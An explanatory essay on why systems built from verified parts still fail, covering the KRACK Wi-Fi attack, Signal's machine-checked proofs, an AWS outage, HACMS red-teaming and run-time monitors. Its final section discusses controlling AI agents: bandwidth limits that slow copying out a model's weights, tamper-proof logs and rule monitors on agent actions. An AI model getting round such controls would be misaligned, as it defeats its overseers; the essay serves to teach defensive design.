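| Noninference | Removing all the secret events from a run leaves a possible run | yes | yes |
| Separability | Any possible secret activity can occur with any possible public activity | yes | yes |
| Perfect security property | A run stays possible if its secret events are removed, or if a secret event is inserted where it could have occurred | yes | yes |

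McCullough proposed a further property that survives any connection, called restrictiveness, and proved this in *A hookup theorem for multilevel security* (1990).

Separability also rejects some harmless systems. A device that copies every public event to a confidential archive, at any time after the event, reveals nothing secret, but it violates separability because the archive's contents depend on public events. The perfect security property accepts the device, because removing the archive's entries leaves a run in which the device has not yet written anything, and the device can add its next entry at any point after the matching public event. Zakinthinos and Lee proved that the perfect security property is the weakest property that prevents all information flow from secret to public users, as they define information flow. They accepted that designers may have to settle for a weaker property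 if a necessary component does not satisfy this one.

A system's structure can sometimes make it secure without any proofs about its components. Mantel (2002), in *On the Composition of Secure Systems*, observes that a system satisfies most information-flow properties if the components handling secrets have no connection to those handling public data. He also found less obvious conditions under which a system is secure even though its parts have not been separately proved secure.

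Reich (2018), in *Two limitations of our knowledge of quality*, calls a property compositional if its value for the whole can be calculated from its values for the parts, as mass can, and emergent if it cannot. Security can be either, depending on which definition of it the designers choose to prove. Separability composes but generalized noninterference does not, so Reich is too sweeping in giving security as an example of an emergent property.

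All four properties in the table concern only which runs are possible, not how likely they are. Suppose a system publishes its secret bit 99 times out of 100 and the opposite bit otherwise. Every combination of secret and output can occur, so the system satisfies even separability, although a single output almost reveals the secret. Ruling out such leaks requires a model with probabilities, which McLean considered much harder to work with.

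## Why do systems built from verified parts still misbehave?

WPA2, for years the standard security protocol for Wi-Fi, has two main parts. A handshake gives the user's device and the access point a fresh key, and an encryption method uses that key to protect each packet of data. Researchers had published security proofs for both, but *Key Reinstallation Attacks* (Vanhoef and Piessens, 2017) showed how an attacker within radio range could decrypt packets without learning the password or the key.

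### A Wi-Fi message that arrives twice

The handshake consists of four messages:

1. The access point sends the device a random number.
2. The device sends back a random number of its own. Each side can now combine both numbers with a secret they already share, and so compute the same new key.
3. The access point confirms that it has the key.
4. The device acknowledges this, installs the key and starts encrypting.

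To encrypt a packet, the device combines it bit by bit with a keystream, a sequence of bits that depends on the key and a packet counter. Installing the key resets the counter, which then goes up by one with each packet, so every packet has its own keystream.

Radio messages sometimes get lost. If the access point receives no acknowledgement, it sends message 3 again, and the standard tells the device to accept it. To exploit this, the attacker relays messages between the two sides and can hold any of them back.

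- The device receives message 3, sends message 4 and installs the key. The attacker holds back message 4.
- The device encrypts its first packet with counter value 1.
- The access point, still waiting for an acknowledgement, sends message 3 again, and the attacker lets it through.
- The device installs the same key a second time, which resets the counter.
- The device encrypts its next packet with counter value 1 again, and so with the same keystream.

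Suppose the keystream begins 1011 and the two packets begin 0100 and 0110. Encryption flips each bit of the packet where the keystream has a 1, so the attacker sees 1111 and 1101. These differ only in the third bit, and so do the original packets, because encryption flipped the same bits in both. Attackers can often guess the contents of routine network traffic. An attacker who guesses correctly that the first packet begins 0100 then knows that the second begins 0110. With some of WPA2's encryption methods, the attacker can also forge packets.

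Changhua He and colleagues had proved in 2005 that when the handshake finishes, both sides hold the same key and nobody else knows it. This remains true throughout the attack. Their model did not include the moment when a device installs the key, and Vanhoef notes in his conference slides, also called *key reinstallation attacks*, that the proofs did not model retransmissions either. The encryption is secure only if it never uses a counter value twice with the same key. In assume-guarantee terms, the encryption needed an assumption that nobody had proved the handshake would satisfy. The cryptographer Matthew Green similarly wrote in *Falling through the KRACKs* (2017) that people had studied the two mechanisms separately, but apparently not the connection between them.

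Windows and Apple's iOS were not vulnerable to this version of the attack because they ignored the repeated message, contrary to the standard. Some versions of the Wi-Fi software used by Linux and Android were more vulnerable than the standard would suggest, because they erased the key from memory after installing it and the second installation therefore used an all-zero key.

Researchers later modelled the handshake and the encryption together and allowed the attacker to exploit repeated counter values. Their model reproduced the attack, and they proved that certain countermeasures prevent it and a much larger class of attacks. The main repair stops a device from resetting the counter when it reinstalls a key it already uses. But a model of the protocol would still not contain the all-zero key, which came from how one program managed memory. In his slides, Vanhoef therefore called for formal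 verification of implementations as well.

### Signal's guarantees, down to the machine code

In November 2026 Google DeepMind published proofs that link the security goals of the Signal protocol to the compiled code that implements it. The protocol encrypts messages in the Signal app, and variants of it protect WhatsApp and Google Messages. AlphaProof Code, the system that produced the proofs, combines an agent that helps people write specifications with a team of agents that search for proofs in Lean. Chaudhuri and colleagues describe the results as the first to connect protocol-level guarantees to the unmodified code of such a widely used implementation.

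The proofs cover two mechanisms. PQXDH, the handshake that starts a conversation, combines a conventional key exchange with one intended to resist quantum computers. The Triple Ratchet then supplies a new key for every message. Roughly, the app passes its current key through a function that is easy to compute but infeasible to reverse, uses the result as the next key, and deletes the old one. It also mixes in fresh random values from time to time.

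The main properties proved are:

- Handshake secrecy: an attacker cannot learn the key that the handshake produces.
- Authentication: a message that appears to come from the other party really does.
- Forward secrecy: someone who steals today's keys cannot read earlier messages. Reading them would mean reversing the function.
- Post-compromise security: after a theft, later messages become secret again, provided that the attacker does not interfere with the next key update. The thief does not know the fresh random values.

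The attacker in these theorems controls the network and the servers, and can steal long-term keys or everything stored by one party, according to anoni.net's *Machine-checked proofs for Signal's one-to-one chats …* (2026). An attacker who controls the network can repeat old messages, as Vanhoef and Piessens did. The WPA2 proof covered only the steps its authors chose to model, so it could leave out the device's response to a repeated message. The Signal proof takes that response from the machine code, so if a repeated message made the code reuse a key in a way that broke one of the properties, the proof of that property would fail.

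Five people directed the proof work, which took four weeks. The agents wrote about 6.5 million lines of Lean. *Шифрование Signal прошло математическую проверку Google. Но вопросы к безопасности остались* (Antipov, 2026) gives the size of the verified program as 560 kilobytes, or about 140,000 instructions for 64-bit Arm processors. Readers must trust roughly 26,000 lines, of which 18,000 are specifications and definitions and 8,000 describe how the processor executes instructions.

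Human experts reviewed every specification. The team also put two old Signal bugs back into a copy of the code. One kept an unsafe session state, and the other broke a check on a public key when two parties reconnected. In each case the system proved that the altered program was insecure. This is evidence that the specifications are not vacuous, at least for those two kinds of mistake. The work found no new vulnerabilities in Signal's code, but Antipov reports that it uncovered 15 gaps and errors in an earlier academic analysis of the Double Ratchet, which the Triple Ratchet builds on.

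The theorems use two models of cryptography. In the symbolic model, ciphers are perfect, so an attacker without the right key learns nothing from an encrypted message. In the computational model, ciphers are ordinary functions on bits, and the theorem puts an upper limit on an attacker's chance of breaking them. The handshake's secrecy against a future quantum computer is proved only in the symbolic model, and the computational proofs cover only conventional computers. They show that adding the Triple Ratchet's quantum-resistant part does no harm, but not that it provides the extra protection it is supposed to.

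### What surrounds the verified Signal code

Much of what a user would call "Signal" is outside the theorems. EconoTimes' *Google DeepMind Uses AlphaProof Code to Verify a Compiled Signal Harness* (2026) notes that the verified program is a small command-line tool linked to libsignal, Signal's own library. The phone apps were not verified, and the results apply to them only if they run the same protocol code unchanged, as *DeepMind AI formally verifies Signal's encryption code* explains. The theorems also don't cover group chats, key generation or leaks through timing or power use.

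The proofs also assume that the basic cryptographic functions do what they should, without checking their code. Bugs do occur in this code. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) documents thirteen vulnerabilities that escaped verification in two cryptographic libraries, nine of them in unverified code. One arose because different versions of a library stored a number's bytes in different orders. The bytes 1 and 2 mean 258 in one order and 513 in the other. The bug caused real decryption failures in the quantum-resistant part of Signal's ratchet.

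The theorems also assume that each party already holds the other's genuine identity key, so they do not cover an impostor at first contact. They further assume that each party uses a single device. Attackers have found ways to link their own device to someone else's account, so that it receives the messages as a legitimate device. The attacker can then read the conversation even though the encryption does exactly what the theorems require.

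### The race that emptied a DNS record

The Wi-Fi attack needed an adversary to delay a message at the right moment, but ordinary delays can be enough to cause a failure in a large computing service. Late on 19 October 2025, DynamoDB, an Amazon Web Services (AWS) database service, became unreachable in the Northern Virginia region. Many other AWS services depend on it, so the failure spread. Amazon described the causes in its *Summary of the Amazon DynamoDB Service Disruption in the Northern Virginia (US-EAST-1) Region* (2025).

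Programs find DynamoDB through the Domain Name System (DNS), which translates a name into numerical addresses. DynamoDB has so many servers that software updates its DNS records automatically. One component, the Planner, regularly produces a new plan that lists the addresses to use. Three copies of another component, the Enactor, run independently and apply the plans. If one copy fails, the others carry on.

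Before applying a plan, an Enactor checks that the plan is newer than the one in use. After applying it, the Enactor deletes plans that are much older. Each rule is sensible on its own. The table shows how they combined, using illustrative plan numbers.

| Step | Slow Enactor | Fast Enactor | Plan in use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | checks that plan 10 is newer than plan 9 | – | 9 |
| 2 | waits, because of unusual delays | checks and applies plan 20 | 20 |
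| 3 | applies plan 10 | starts its clean-up | 10 |
| 4 | – | deletes plan 10 as out of date | none |

The slow Enactor's check was correct when made but out of date by the time the Enactor acted. The clean-up assumed that old plans were no longer in use, which the check guarantees only if nothing happens between checking and applying. Deleting plan 10 removed every address for DynamoDB in the region. It also left the records in an inconsistent state that prevented any Enactor from applying newer plans, so engineers had to repair the records by hand.

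Amazon's account does not include whether anyone had formally modelled this automation, so the outage is not evidence that a proof failed. The company uses formal methods widely. In *Systems Correctness Practices at Amazon Web Services* (2025), Marc Brooker and Ankush Desai describe more than a decade of modelling designs, first in the specification language TLA+ and later also in P, which represents a system as state machines exchanging messages. DynamoDB is among the services whose teams have used P. Another tool, PObserve, helps detect differences between the design and the code by comparing the logs of running systems with their formal models.

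These methods can find races much subtler than the one in the table. Chris Newcombe and colleagues reported in *How Amazon Web Services Uses Formal Methods* (2015) that model checking had found a bug in DynamoDB's replication design that could lose data. The shortest sequence of events leading to the data loss had 35 steps, and the bug had survived design reviews and extensive testing. A model of the DNS automation would need two Enactors, an arbitrary delay between checking and applying, and the clean-up. With these and the invariant "nobody deletes the plan in use", a model checker should find the four-step failure almost at once. If the model left out either the delay or the clean-up, the checker would find nothing wrong.

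### Overload that outlasts its cause

Engineers restored the DNS records by 2:25 a.m. Pacific time, about two and a half hours after the outage began. But customers could not start new virtual machines in the region until after 10:30 a.m., and some of the new machines had connection problems until early afternoon.

Amazon runs these virtual machines on physical servers, and a management system holds a lease on each server and must keep renewing it. The renewals depend on DynamoDB, so the leases gradually expired during the outage. When DynamoDB came back, the management system tried to re-establish leases with a huge number of servers at once. The attempts took so long that they timed out, and the system put them back in the queue. Amazon calls this "congestive collapse". Its engineers had no established recovery procedure. They eventually limited incoming work and restarted some of the management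 computers, which emptied the queues, and the leases were back by 5:28.

*Metastable Failures in Distributed Systems* (Nathan Bronson and colleagues, 2021) describes this kind of failure, in which a trigger overloads a system and the overload sustains itself after the trigger has gone.

Suppose a server can handle 300 requests a second and its users send 280. A program that waits more than one second for an answer sends its request once more. The server doesn't detect that the first copy is now pointless, so it handles both. Normally every answer arrives quickly and no program sends a request twice.

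Suppose the server stops for ten seconds. By the time it restarts, more than 5,000 requests are waiting, including repeats, and they would take about 18 seconds to process. Each new request joins the back of this queue, so its sender gives up waiting and sends it again. The server now receives 560 requests a second, and the queue grows by 260 every second. After ten minutes, a new request has to wait almost nine minutes, even though the number of users has not changed.

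The server can recover without help only if it receives fewer than 150 original requests a second, because it can then keep up even when every request is doubled. Between 150 and 300, it can run well for months and still be unable to recover from a short interruption. Operators keep systems in this range partly because running closer to capacity saves money.

Every component in the example meets its specification. The server handles every request correctly, and the programs correctly repeat requests that have gone unanswered. Even the liveness property "the server eventually handles every request" holds, since each request has a finite queue in front of it. But by the time the server handles a request, the program that sent it has stopped waiting for the answer.

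A specification could set a time limit for answers, which would be a safety property. Newcombe and colleagues considered this unrealistic for Amazon's systems because the underlying disks, networks and operating systems don't guarantee timing. They knew how to use formal specifications to find errors in a design's logic, but not this kind of lasting slowdown. Brooker and Desai likewise treat metastable failures as a gap in approaches based on safety and liveness, and Amazon uses simulation to study them. A simulation can include realistic loads and delays, but it covers only the runs it generates.

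These failures are not rare. *Metastable Failures in the Wild* (Huang, Magnusson and colleagues, 2022) identifies 22 cases at 11 organisations from public incident reports. It attributes at least four of 15 major AWS outages over a decade to metastable failure.

### Leveson and the Mars Polar Lander

Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, argues in *Engineering a Safer World* (2012) that accidents like these need a different approach to safety. Safety engineers traditionally look for components that might fail and protect against each failure. But a system can cause harm even when every component works as specified, and it can remain safe when some components fail. Leveson treats safety as an emergent property of the whole system in its surroundings, so engineers cannot tell whether a chemical plant is safe by examining one of its valves.

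One of her examples is NASA's Mars Polar Lander, which was lost during its descent on 3 December 1999. The spacecraft sent no data during the landing, so investigators had to work out the most probable cause from tests and the design. The lander had three legs, each with a sensor to detect contact with the ground. In simplified form, its software did this every hundredth of a second:

```
if a leg reports contact twice in a row then
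    landed := true
if altitude ≤ 40 metres and landed then
    stop the engines
```

The legs unfolded about 1,500 metres above the surface. The jolt could make a sensor report contact for two readings in a row, which set `landed` to true, and the software never reset it to false. When the lander reached 40 metres, still falling at about 13 metres a second, the software stopped the engines. Gaining speed as it fell, the lander would have hit the ground at about 22 metres a second, or 80 kilometres an hour.

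The legs unfolded as they should, and the sensors responded to movement. The software detected two readings in a row, as its requirements specified. A proof that the software met those requirements would have succeeded, but the spacecraft would still have crashed.

Supporters of formal methods can reply that the proof would have been about the wrong system, because the property that mattered was "the engines stop only when the lander is on the ground". If engineers modelled the software, legs and altitude together, and let the sensors report contact when the legs unfold, a model checker would find the fatal sequence. It would also confirm that setting `landed` to false at 40 metres fixes the problem. Gleirscher and Kugele generalise this reply. Once engineers have divided a system into components, they can express its safety as a combination of component properties, then show that the design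 refines a safety specification for the whole system.

That is a good answer to the claim that proofs can only be about parts, but it requires engineers to know which interactions to include. Some engineers on the lander project did know. The review board found that tests had already shown false signals when the legs unfolded, and that the people responsible for the whole system intended the software to ignore them. The software requirements did not describe these signals, so the programmers did not allow for them. A formal model written from the same requirements would also have left them out.

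Gleirscher and Kugele's scheme therefore needs a second argument besides the refinement proof, to show that the safety specification itself excludes every relevant hazard. They discuss a mobile robot that could kill someone without any component failing, because it was never designed to stop early for moving obstacles. Whether the missing feature counts as a fault depends on what people expect of such robots. Leveson's method looks for omissions like this by working backwards from the accidents people want to prevent, to the hazardous situations that lead to them, and then to the commands that would be unsafe in each situation. For the lander, that would mean first asking when stopping the engines could destroy the spacecraft, and then whether the software counts sensor readings correctly. The answers can become the specification for a proof, so the two approaches work better together than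 the dispute suggests.

Leveson's argument also covers operators, managers and regulators, whose decisions affect how a system behaves. Engineers can model some of these decisions, such as the order in which an operator presses buttons, but it is much harder to write down the possible behaviours of an organisation under pressure to save money.

Modelling the interaction also requires someone with access to all the parts. Ledinot (2021), in *CPS Engineering*, considers this a particular problem for systems whose components have separate owners. One of his examples is four cranes lifting a load too heavy for any one of them. Suppose the load weighs 36 tonnes and each crane can safely carry 10, so that each carries 9 when they share it equally. If one crane detects a fault and lets its cable go slack to protect itself, the other three must carry 12 tonnes each on average. Letting the cable go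 slack is safe for a crane working alone but dangerous for the group, and a manufacturer that verifies only its own crane has no reason to notice.

Ledinot, who works for the engineering company Thales, argues that interactions overlooked during design now cause as much concern as component failures. He also lists as an open problem the lack of any measure of how thoroughly engineers have verified a whole system's behaviour. Testers can at least count how many lines of a program they have run, but a team that models how components interact has no comparable figure for the interactions it has missed.

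## Can a small proof protect a large unverified system?

Most large systems contain far more code than anyone has verified. Engineers can still guarantee some properties of the whole system if a small verified part limits what the rest can do. A verified kernel can confine unverified programs to certain resources, and a verified monitor can overrule an unverified controller before it causes harm. Automatic tools can also rule out one kind of fault in all of the code.

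### Confining unverified programs

The seL4 security theorems hold whatever the programs running on the kernel do. Potts and colleagues use this to divide a system into trusted components, which people verify, and untrusted ones, which they assume to be malicious. Engineers then have to prove that:

- the system starts with the access rights its designers intended;
- the kernel and the other trusted components behave correctly;
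- the untrusted components cannot violate the desired property, however they use their rights.

The last proof needs no facts about the untrusted code, so it does not get harder as that code grows. Potts and colleagues say that a system of a million lines could rely on a few tens of thousands of verified lines. At the seL4 rate, verifying 30,000 lines would take about 70 person-years, compared with 2,300 for the full million.

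The US defence research agency DARPA tested this approach on real vehicles between 2012 and 2017, in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS). Its aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly with or without a pilot. According to *The HACMS program* (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017), the programme assumed that attackers knew the whole design and all the source code but could not touch the vehicle, and that the hardware worked correctly.

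### Rebuilding a helicopter's software

A red team of professional security testers first attacked the original aircraft. They connected to the quadcopter in flight, made it ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and took over the controls. They broke into the helicopter within an hour, according to Cofer, Gacek and colleagues in *A Formal Approach to Constructing Secure Air Vehicle Software*. The weaknesses were configuration and memory errors in components from other suppliers.

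Each rebuilt aircraft has two computers. The flight computer reads the sensors and controls the motors, while the mission computer communicates with the ground and runs equipment such as the camera. The helicopter's original mission software was a single program of 87,000 lines of C++ running on Linux. Klein, Andronick and colleagues, in *Formally Verified Software in the Real World*, describe in simplified form how Boeing's engineers rebuilt it:

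1. They put the existing software, together with Linux, in a virtual machine on seL4. This did not improve security but made the next step possible.
2. They split the software between several virtual machines with narrow channels between them, which separated the camera from communication with the ground.
3. They rewrote the communication, encryption and mission-management parts to run directly on seL4. The camera software stayed in its Linux virtual machine.
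4. They assessed the security of the whole system from its components and the connections between them.

On the quadcopter, for example, only the encryption component can pass messages to the driver for the flight computer, and it checks that each command came from the ground station before forwarding it. An attacker who controls Linux can send messages to the encryption component, but cannot read its keys or reach the flight computer directly. The engineers therefore have to trust seL4, its configuration and a few small components, but not Linux.

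The helicopter's flight computer ran VxWorks, a commercial operating system without a formal proof. The designers accepted this because the mission computer stood between it and the outside world. If a genuine command could trigger a bug in the flight software, this isolation would not help.

### What the red team tried

Fisher reports in *DARPA's HACMS Program* that the red team had the documentation, source code and compiled programs, and that its members attended design meetings. After the first phase of rebuilding, the team spent six weeks trying to break into the quadcopter by radio and failed.

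After the second phase, the attackers also received administrator access to the Linux virtual machine, as if an earlier attack on it had succeeded. This let them run any code they liked there. In another six weeks, they found no way to escape the virtual machine or disturb the flight of either aircraft. In one test, they attacked from inside the quadcopter while it was flying and destroyed the camera application, but the quadcopter kept flying normally.

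In February 2017, testers carried out two attacks on the helicopter as it flew near Mesa, Arizona, with a safety pilot on board. In one, a tampered USB device released a virus designed to spread through the mission software and disable the camera. In the other, the testers used malicious camera software to try to reroute the helicopter into airspace they had declared off limits. Both attacks failed, and the pilot never touched the controls.

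According to DARPA's *HACMS*, a case study on the agency's website, nobody has yet hacked the system. The red team's own final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), is more qualified. It credits the programme with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but lists weaknesses that remained at the end:

- An aircraft could leave the area that its software was supposed to keep it inside.
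- Attackers could make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles.
- Communications were still vulnerable, partly because the programme had excluded much of communications security from its scope.
- Engineers who were not experts in the tools could believe they had guarantees that the tools did not provide.

Draper attributes the first two to specifications that did not match what people wanted, so these failures do not contradict the proofs.

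Klein and colleagues point out that the successful tests do not prove that the aircraft are secure. The researchers proved several properties of the quadcopter as a whole, including that it drops any message it cannot authenticate. But no end-to-end theorem connects the kernel's proofs to the security of a complete aircraft. The researchers argued that step informally, and their proofs about communication between components covered only one of the available communication methods. The kernel's guarantees also do not cover timing. The approach works best when a property follows from how components are connected. If the property depends on the detailed behaviour of many large components, engineers have to verify those components too.

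### A verified backup for an unverified controller

A flight controller can't be isolated from the motors as a camera can, because it has to control them. If the controller is too complex to verify, engineers can use run-time assurance, which adds a simpler backup controller and a monitor that switches to it when needed.

*Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2022) describes how a system of this kind saved a student pilot over Arizona in May 2016. The student passed out in a hard turn, and the F-16 dropped from over 17,000 feet to under 8,000 in less than ten seconds. The automatic system predicted a collision with the ground, levelled the wings and pulled the aircraft up with less than 3,000 feet to spare. The main controller here was a person, but the same design works when it is a program. Engineers can replace the main controller without verifying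 the monitor again, because the monitor does not depend on how it works.

The hard part is deciding when to switch. A car two feet from a wall and travelling at 100 miles an hour has not yet hit anything, but no backup can save it. Some monitors simulate the main controller for a few seconds and switch if they predict an accident. *Searching for Optimal Runtime Assurance via Reachability and Reinforcement Learning* (2023) points out that this may be too late, because of inertia and delays. The switching condition therefore has to concern the backup:

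The main controller may stay in charge only if the backup could take over in every state reachable before the next check and still keep the system safe.

If the condition holds at one check, the backup can still take over safely at the next. The monitor then either confirms the condition again or switches to the backup. So the system never enters a state the backup cannot handle, as long as the backup works and the model of the system is right.

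In *SOTER*, Desai, Ghosh and colleagues (2018) proved a version of this argument for robots. Their monitor looks two intervals ahead because the backup also runs at intervals and may not act immediately. They treat the main controller as a black box and consider every command it might issue within a known range, so it can be a neural network or a program from another company.

### Stopping before a wall

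Suppose a robot car is heading for a wall at v = 10 metres per second. It can brake at b = 5 m/s² and accelerate at no more than A = 2 m/s², and its monitor checks every ε = 0.5 seconds. The backup brakes as hard as possible.

Mitsch, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *Formal Verification of Obstacle Avoidance and Navigation of Ground Robots*, proved by machine that a robot never hits a stationary obstacle if it accelerates only when its distance from the obstacle is greater than

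v²/2b + (A/b + 1)(Aε²/2 + εv)

The first term is the distance the car needs to brake from its current speed. The second allows for the worst case before the next check by adding the distance the car covers at full acceleration to the extra braking distance for the speed it gains. Here the first term is 100/10 = 10 metres and the second is 1.4 × 5.25 = 7.35 metres, so the car needs more than 17.35 metres to continue.

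The table follows a car that starts 20 metres from the wall and accelerates as hard as it can until the monitor intervenes.

| Time | Speed | Distance to wall | Distance needed to continue | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 10 m/s | 20 m | 17.35 m | continue |
| 0.5 s | 11 m/s | 14.75 m | 20.15 m | brake |
| 2.7 s | 0 m/s | 2.65 m | – | stopped |

A monitor that checked only whether the car could stop from its current position would fail. At 10 m/s and 12 metres from the wall, the car needs 10 metres to stop, so this monitor would let it continue. Half a second later, the car could be 6.75 metres from the wall and need 12.1 metres to stop.

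ε must also include any delay in the brakes. If they could take another half second to respond, ε would have to be one second, and the distance needed would rise from 17.35 to 25.4 metres. The car in the table would then have to brake at the first check.

For moving obstacles, Mitsch and colleagues proved a weaker property, that the robot will have stopped before any collision. If a person near the car can move at up to 2 m/s, the car needs 22.75 metres of clearance to continue, and the person could still walk into it after it has stopped. This property also allows the car to stop where an approaching vehicle can't avoid it, so a stronger version requires the robot to leave other vehicles enough room to brake.

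These results all depend on the value of b. On a wet road, the brakes might achieve only 3 m/s². The car in the table would then start braking 14.75 metres from the wall but need about 20 metres to stop, so it would hit the wall at nearly 6 m/s. Draper traced the HACMS ground vehicle's crashes to a similar problem, a poor model of how quickly it could slow down. To be safe, engineers can assume weaker brakes, but the backup will then take over more often.

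Desai and colleagues tried their method on a drone. Its standard autopilot flew fast but sometimes overshot its route and hit obstacles. With a monitor and backup, the drone stayed safe even when the researchers added bugs to the main controller. They protected route planning, steering and battery use with separate monitors, and proved that the guarantees combine if each module controls different outputs. They assumed that the drone's estimates of its position and speed were accurate within known limits. In their case study, the obstacles were stationary and known in advance, and there was no wind.

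A monitor must also decide when to return control to the main controller. If it does so too early, the system may keep switching back and forth. Desai and colleagues return control only when no command could make the system unsafe within the next two intervals. *Towards Safe Path Tracking Using the Simplex Architecture* (2025) instead has the monitor wait until the backup has had time to stabilise the vehicle. Newer work tries to interrupt the main controller less often. In *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026), the monitor chooses among several backups and works out during operation where each one is safe.

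Run-time assurance suits dangers that people can define by measurements such as distance and speed. It also requires a backup that is simple enough to verify and can always keep the system safe.

### One property across all the code

A monitor checks a system while it runs, whereas compilers and static analysers can exclude some faults beforehand, without a separate specification for each program. They usually target memory errors, because in a language such as C a single faulty write can corrupt data anywhere in the program.

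The HACMS researchers wrote much of their new code in Ivory, a language designed to prevent memory errors. Ivory's arrays have fixed lengths, its pointers can never be null, and programmers cannot do arithmetic on pointers. If no single operation can access memory it shouldn't, no sequence of operations can, so checking small pieces of code establishes a property of the whole program.

By the end of the first phase, the quadcopter had about 80,000 lines of high-assurance code, and the researchers had proved it free of memory errors. In its final assessment, which Cofer and colleagues quote, the red team found no memory corruption in any of the formally verified components it examined.

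Rewriting software in a safer language takes a lot of work, so developers often analyse their existing code instead. Facebook built an analyser called Infer for this purpose. Fisher and colleagues reported in 2017 that it could process millions of lines of code. It took four hours to analyse all the code for Facebook's Android and iOS apps, but less than ten minutes for a single change. Developers had to deal with any problems it found before adding the change to the shared code.

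Each false alarm in such a process holds up a change. Infer handled thousands of changes a day. If there were 2,000 and it wrongly flagged one in 20, it would delay 100 correct changes every day.

Infer looked for only two kinds of fault: following a null pointer and failing to release a resource such as an open file. Fisher and colleagues describe a general trade-off between how much code a method can handle and how much it can prove about that code. At the time, the simplest automatic methods could handle as much code as people could write, while proof assistants could establish full functional correctness, but only for programs of up to about 100,000 lines.

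### What a confined program can still do

Confinement limits a program's authority, but the program can still misuse the authority it has. The theorem about the xv6 kernel shows this limit. When a user types `seccomp xx`, xv6 runs the unverified program `xx` in a sandbox. Kaashoek and Zeldovich proved that the kernel remains safe whatever `xx` does. They also proved that `xx` can change files only through the file descriptors (tokens for open files) that it inherits when it starts.

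The program also keeps its access to the console, so the theorem does not limit what appears there until the machine next restarts. Even with the kernel working exactly as specified, `xx` could print a copy of the shell's prompt to make the user think it had finished, falsely report that the disk had failed, or, if the user had directed its output to a file, fill that file with false data.

The same problem affects the helicopter. Its camera can lock on to a point on the ground and calculate the coordinates, and the helicopter then circles that point, according to Aviation Today's *Rockwell Collins-Led Team Demos Ability to Guard Flight Control Software From Attack* (2017). An attacker who controls the camera software could send false coordinates through the channel meant for real ones. seL4 would deliver the message correctly, because the camera has permission to send it.

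Klein, Andronick and colleagues therefore say that the mission software must check the camera's data. The HACMS researchers also gave the helicopter a monitor that overrides other commands to keep it inside a permitted area, and used seL4 to protect the monitor from tampering. If the specification of the area is right, this limits the damage. But the monitor would accept false coordinates inside the area, so the helicopter could still circle the wrong place.

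Human operators have even more authority. The HACMS designers assumed an authorised operator may give any command, including one that destroys the aircraft, because they thought it would be a mistake to decide in advance what a military operator might need to do. Cofer and colleagues acknowledge they have no straightforward defence against an attacker who takes over an operator's identity.

Designers can reduce such risks by granting a program less authority, but the program may then be unable to do its job. If xv6 denied the sandboxed program access to the console, the program could not use the console to deceive the user or to display its results.

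## Can proofs rule out unwanted behaviour in AI systems?

Confinement treats an AI model like any other unverified program and limits what it can reach. Some researchers want to go further and prove that an AI system will behave well with the authority it has. How far they can get depends on what the proof is about. Suppose a company uses an AI agent to read invoices and pay them. Someone might try to prove something about:

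- the ordinary software around the model, which supplies the invoices and passes payment requests to the bank;
- the trained network, a huge collection of numbers that turns the text of an invoice into the agent's next step;
- the effects of the agent's actions, such as whether the money reaches a genuine supplier.

### The software around the model

The software that runs a model is ordinary code, so the methods used to verify kernels and protocols also work on it. *AI Security Priorities* (2026), a research agenda, lists guarantees that verified infrastructure could provide in a data centre. For example, verified network equipment could limit how much data an agent can upload, and verified logging software could guarantee that the record of the agent's actions is complete and unaltered.

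Suppose the weights of a neural network, the numbers set by training, fill one terabyte, and the equipment limits outgoing data to at most one gigabyte a day. Copying the weights out through that equipment would take at least 1,000 days, whatever the software inside does. But the same limit would not stop an agent from leaking a password, which is only a few bytes long.

Engineers can also check an agent's steps against explicit rules. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey of such methods, describes monitors that check temporal-logic rules while an agent runs. These monitors add only milliseconds per rule. Other tools check a whole workflow before it starts. For the invoice agent, one rule might be "never pay an invoice before a manager has approved it". A tool can represent this rule as a machine with two states, "waiting" and "approved". An approval moves the machine to "approved",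 and a payment while it is still "waiting" breaks the rule.

The tool checks a workflow in advance by pairing each step with each state the rule could be in when the agent reaches that step. If the workflow has a shortcut for urgent invoices that skips the manager, the tool will find that the agent can reach the payment step while the rule is still in its waiting state. The rule has two states, so a workflow of 50 steps has at most 100 pairs and the search is quick. The result holds whatever the network outputs, as long as every payment has to go through the workflow.

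This works because the software records approvals. The company would also like to enforce the rule "pay only genuine invoices", but no step in the workflow records whether an invoice is genuine. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* lists translating requirements from ordinary language into logic as one of the field's unsolved problems.

### Local robustness of a network

In one respect a trained network is an ideal subject for a proof, because it is already a precise mathematical function. In a simple network, each unit multiplies its inputs by fixed weights, adds the results and replaces a negative total with zero. Researchers have concentrated on a property called local robustness. A network f is robust at an input p, within distance ε, if:

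For every input x that differs from p by at most ε in each coordinate, f(x) is the same answer as f(p).

For a network that labels photographs, this means that changing the brightness of every pixel by up to ε never changes the label.

Consider a tiny network with two inputs, x₁ and x₂:

```
h₁ = max(0, x₁ + x₂)
h₂ = max(0, x₁ − x₂)
y  = h₁ − h₂
```

It outputs "stop" if y is above zero and "go" otherwise. At the point (1, 0.5), h₁ is 1.5 and h₂ is 0.5, so y is 1 and the output is "stop". To check whether this output is robust within 0.3, a verifier can first calculate ranges. x₁ lies between 0.7 and 1.3 and x₂ between 0.2 and 0.8, so h₁ is at least 0.9 and h₂ is at most 1.1. These ranges show only that y is at least −0.2, so they do not rule out "go".

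The estimate is too pessimistic because it combines the smallest h₁ with the largest h₂, and no single input produces both. The verifier can do better by splitting the problem into two cases:

- If x₁ ≥ x₂, then h₂ = x₁ − x₂, so y = 2x₂, which is at least 0.4.
- If x₁ < x₂, then h₂ = 0, so y = x₁ + x₂, which is at least 0.9.

In both cases y is above zero, so the answer is robust. *Neural Network Verification is a Programming Language Challenge* (2025) counts more than a dozen verifiers for neural networks, including Marabou, αβ-CROWN and PyRAT.

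### Why the check can take so long

Each unit whose output could be either zero or nonzero can double the number of cases, so 100 such units can produce 2¹⁰⁰ combinations, about 10³⁰. Good verifiers rule out most combinations without checking them one by one, but no known method is fast for every network, because a network can encode a hard logical puzzle.

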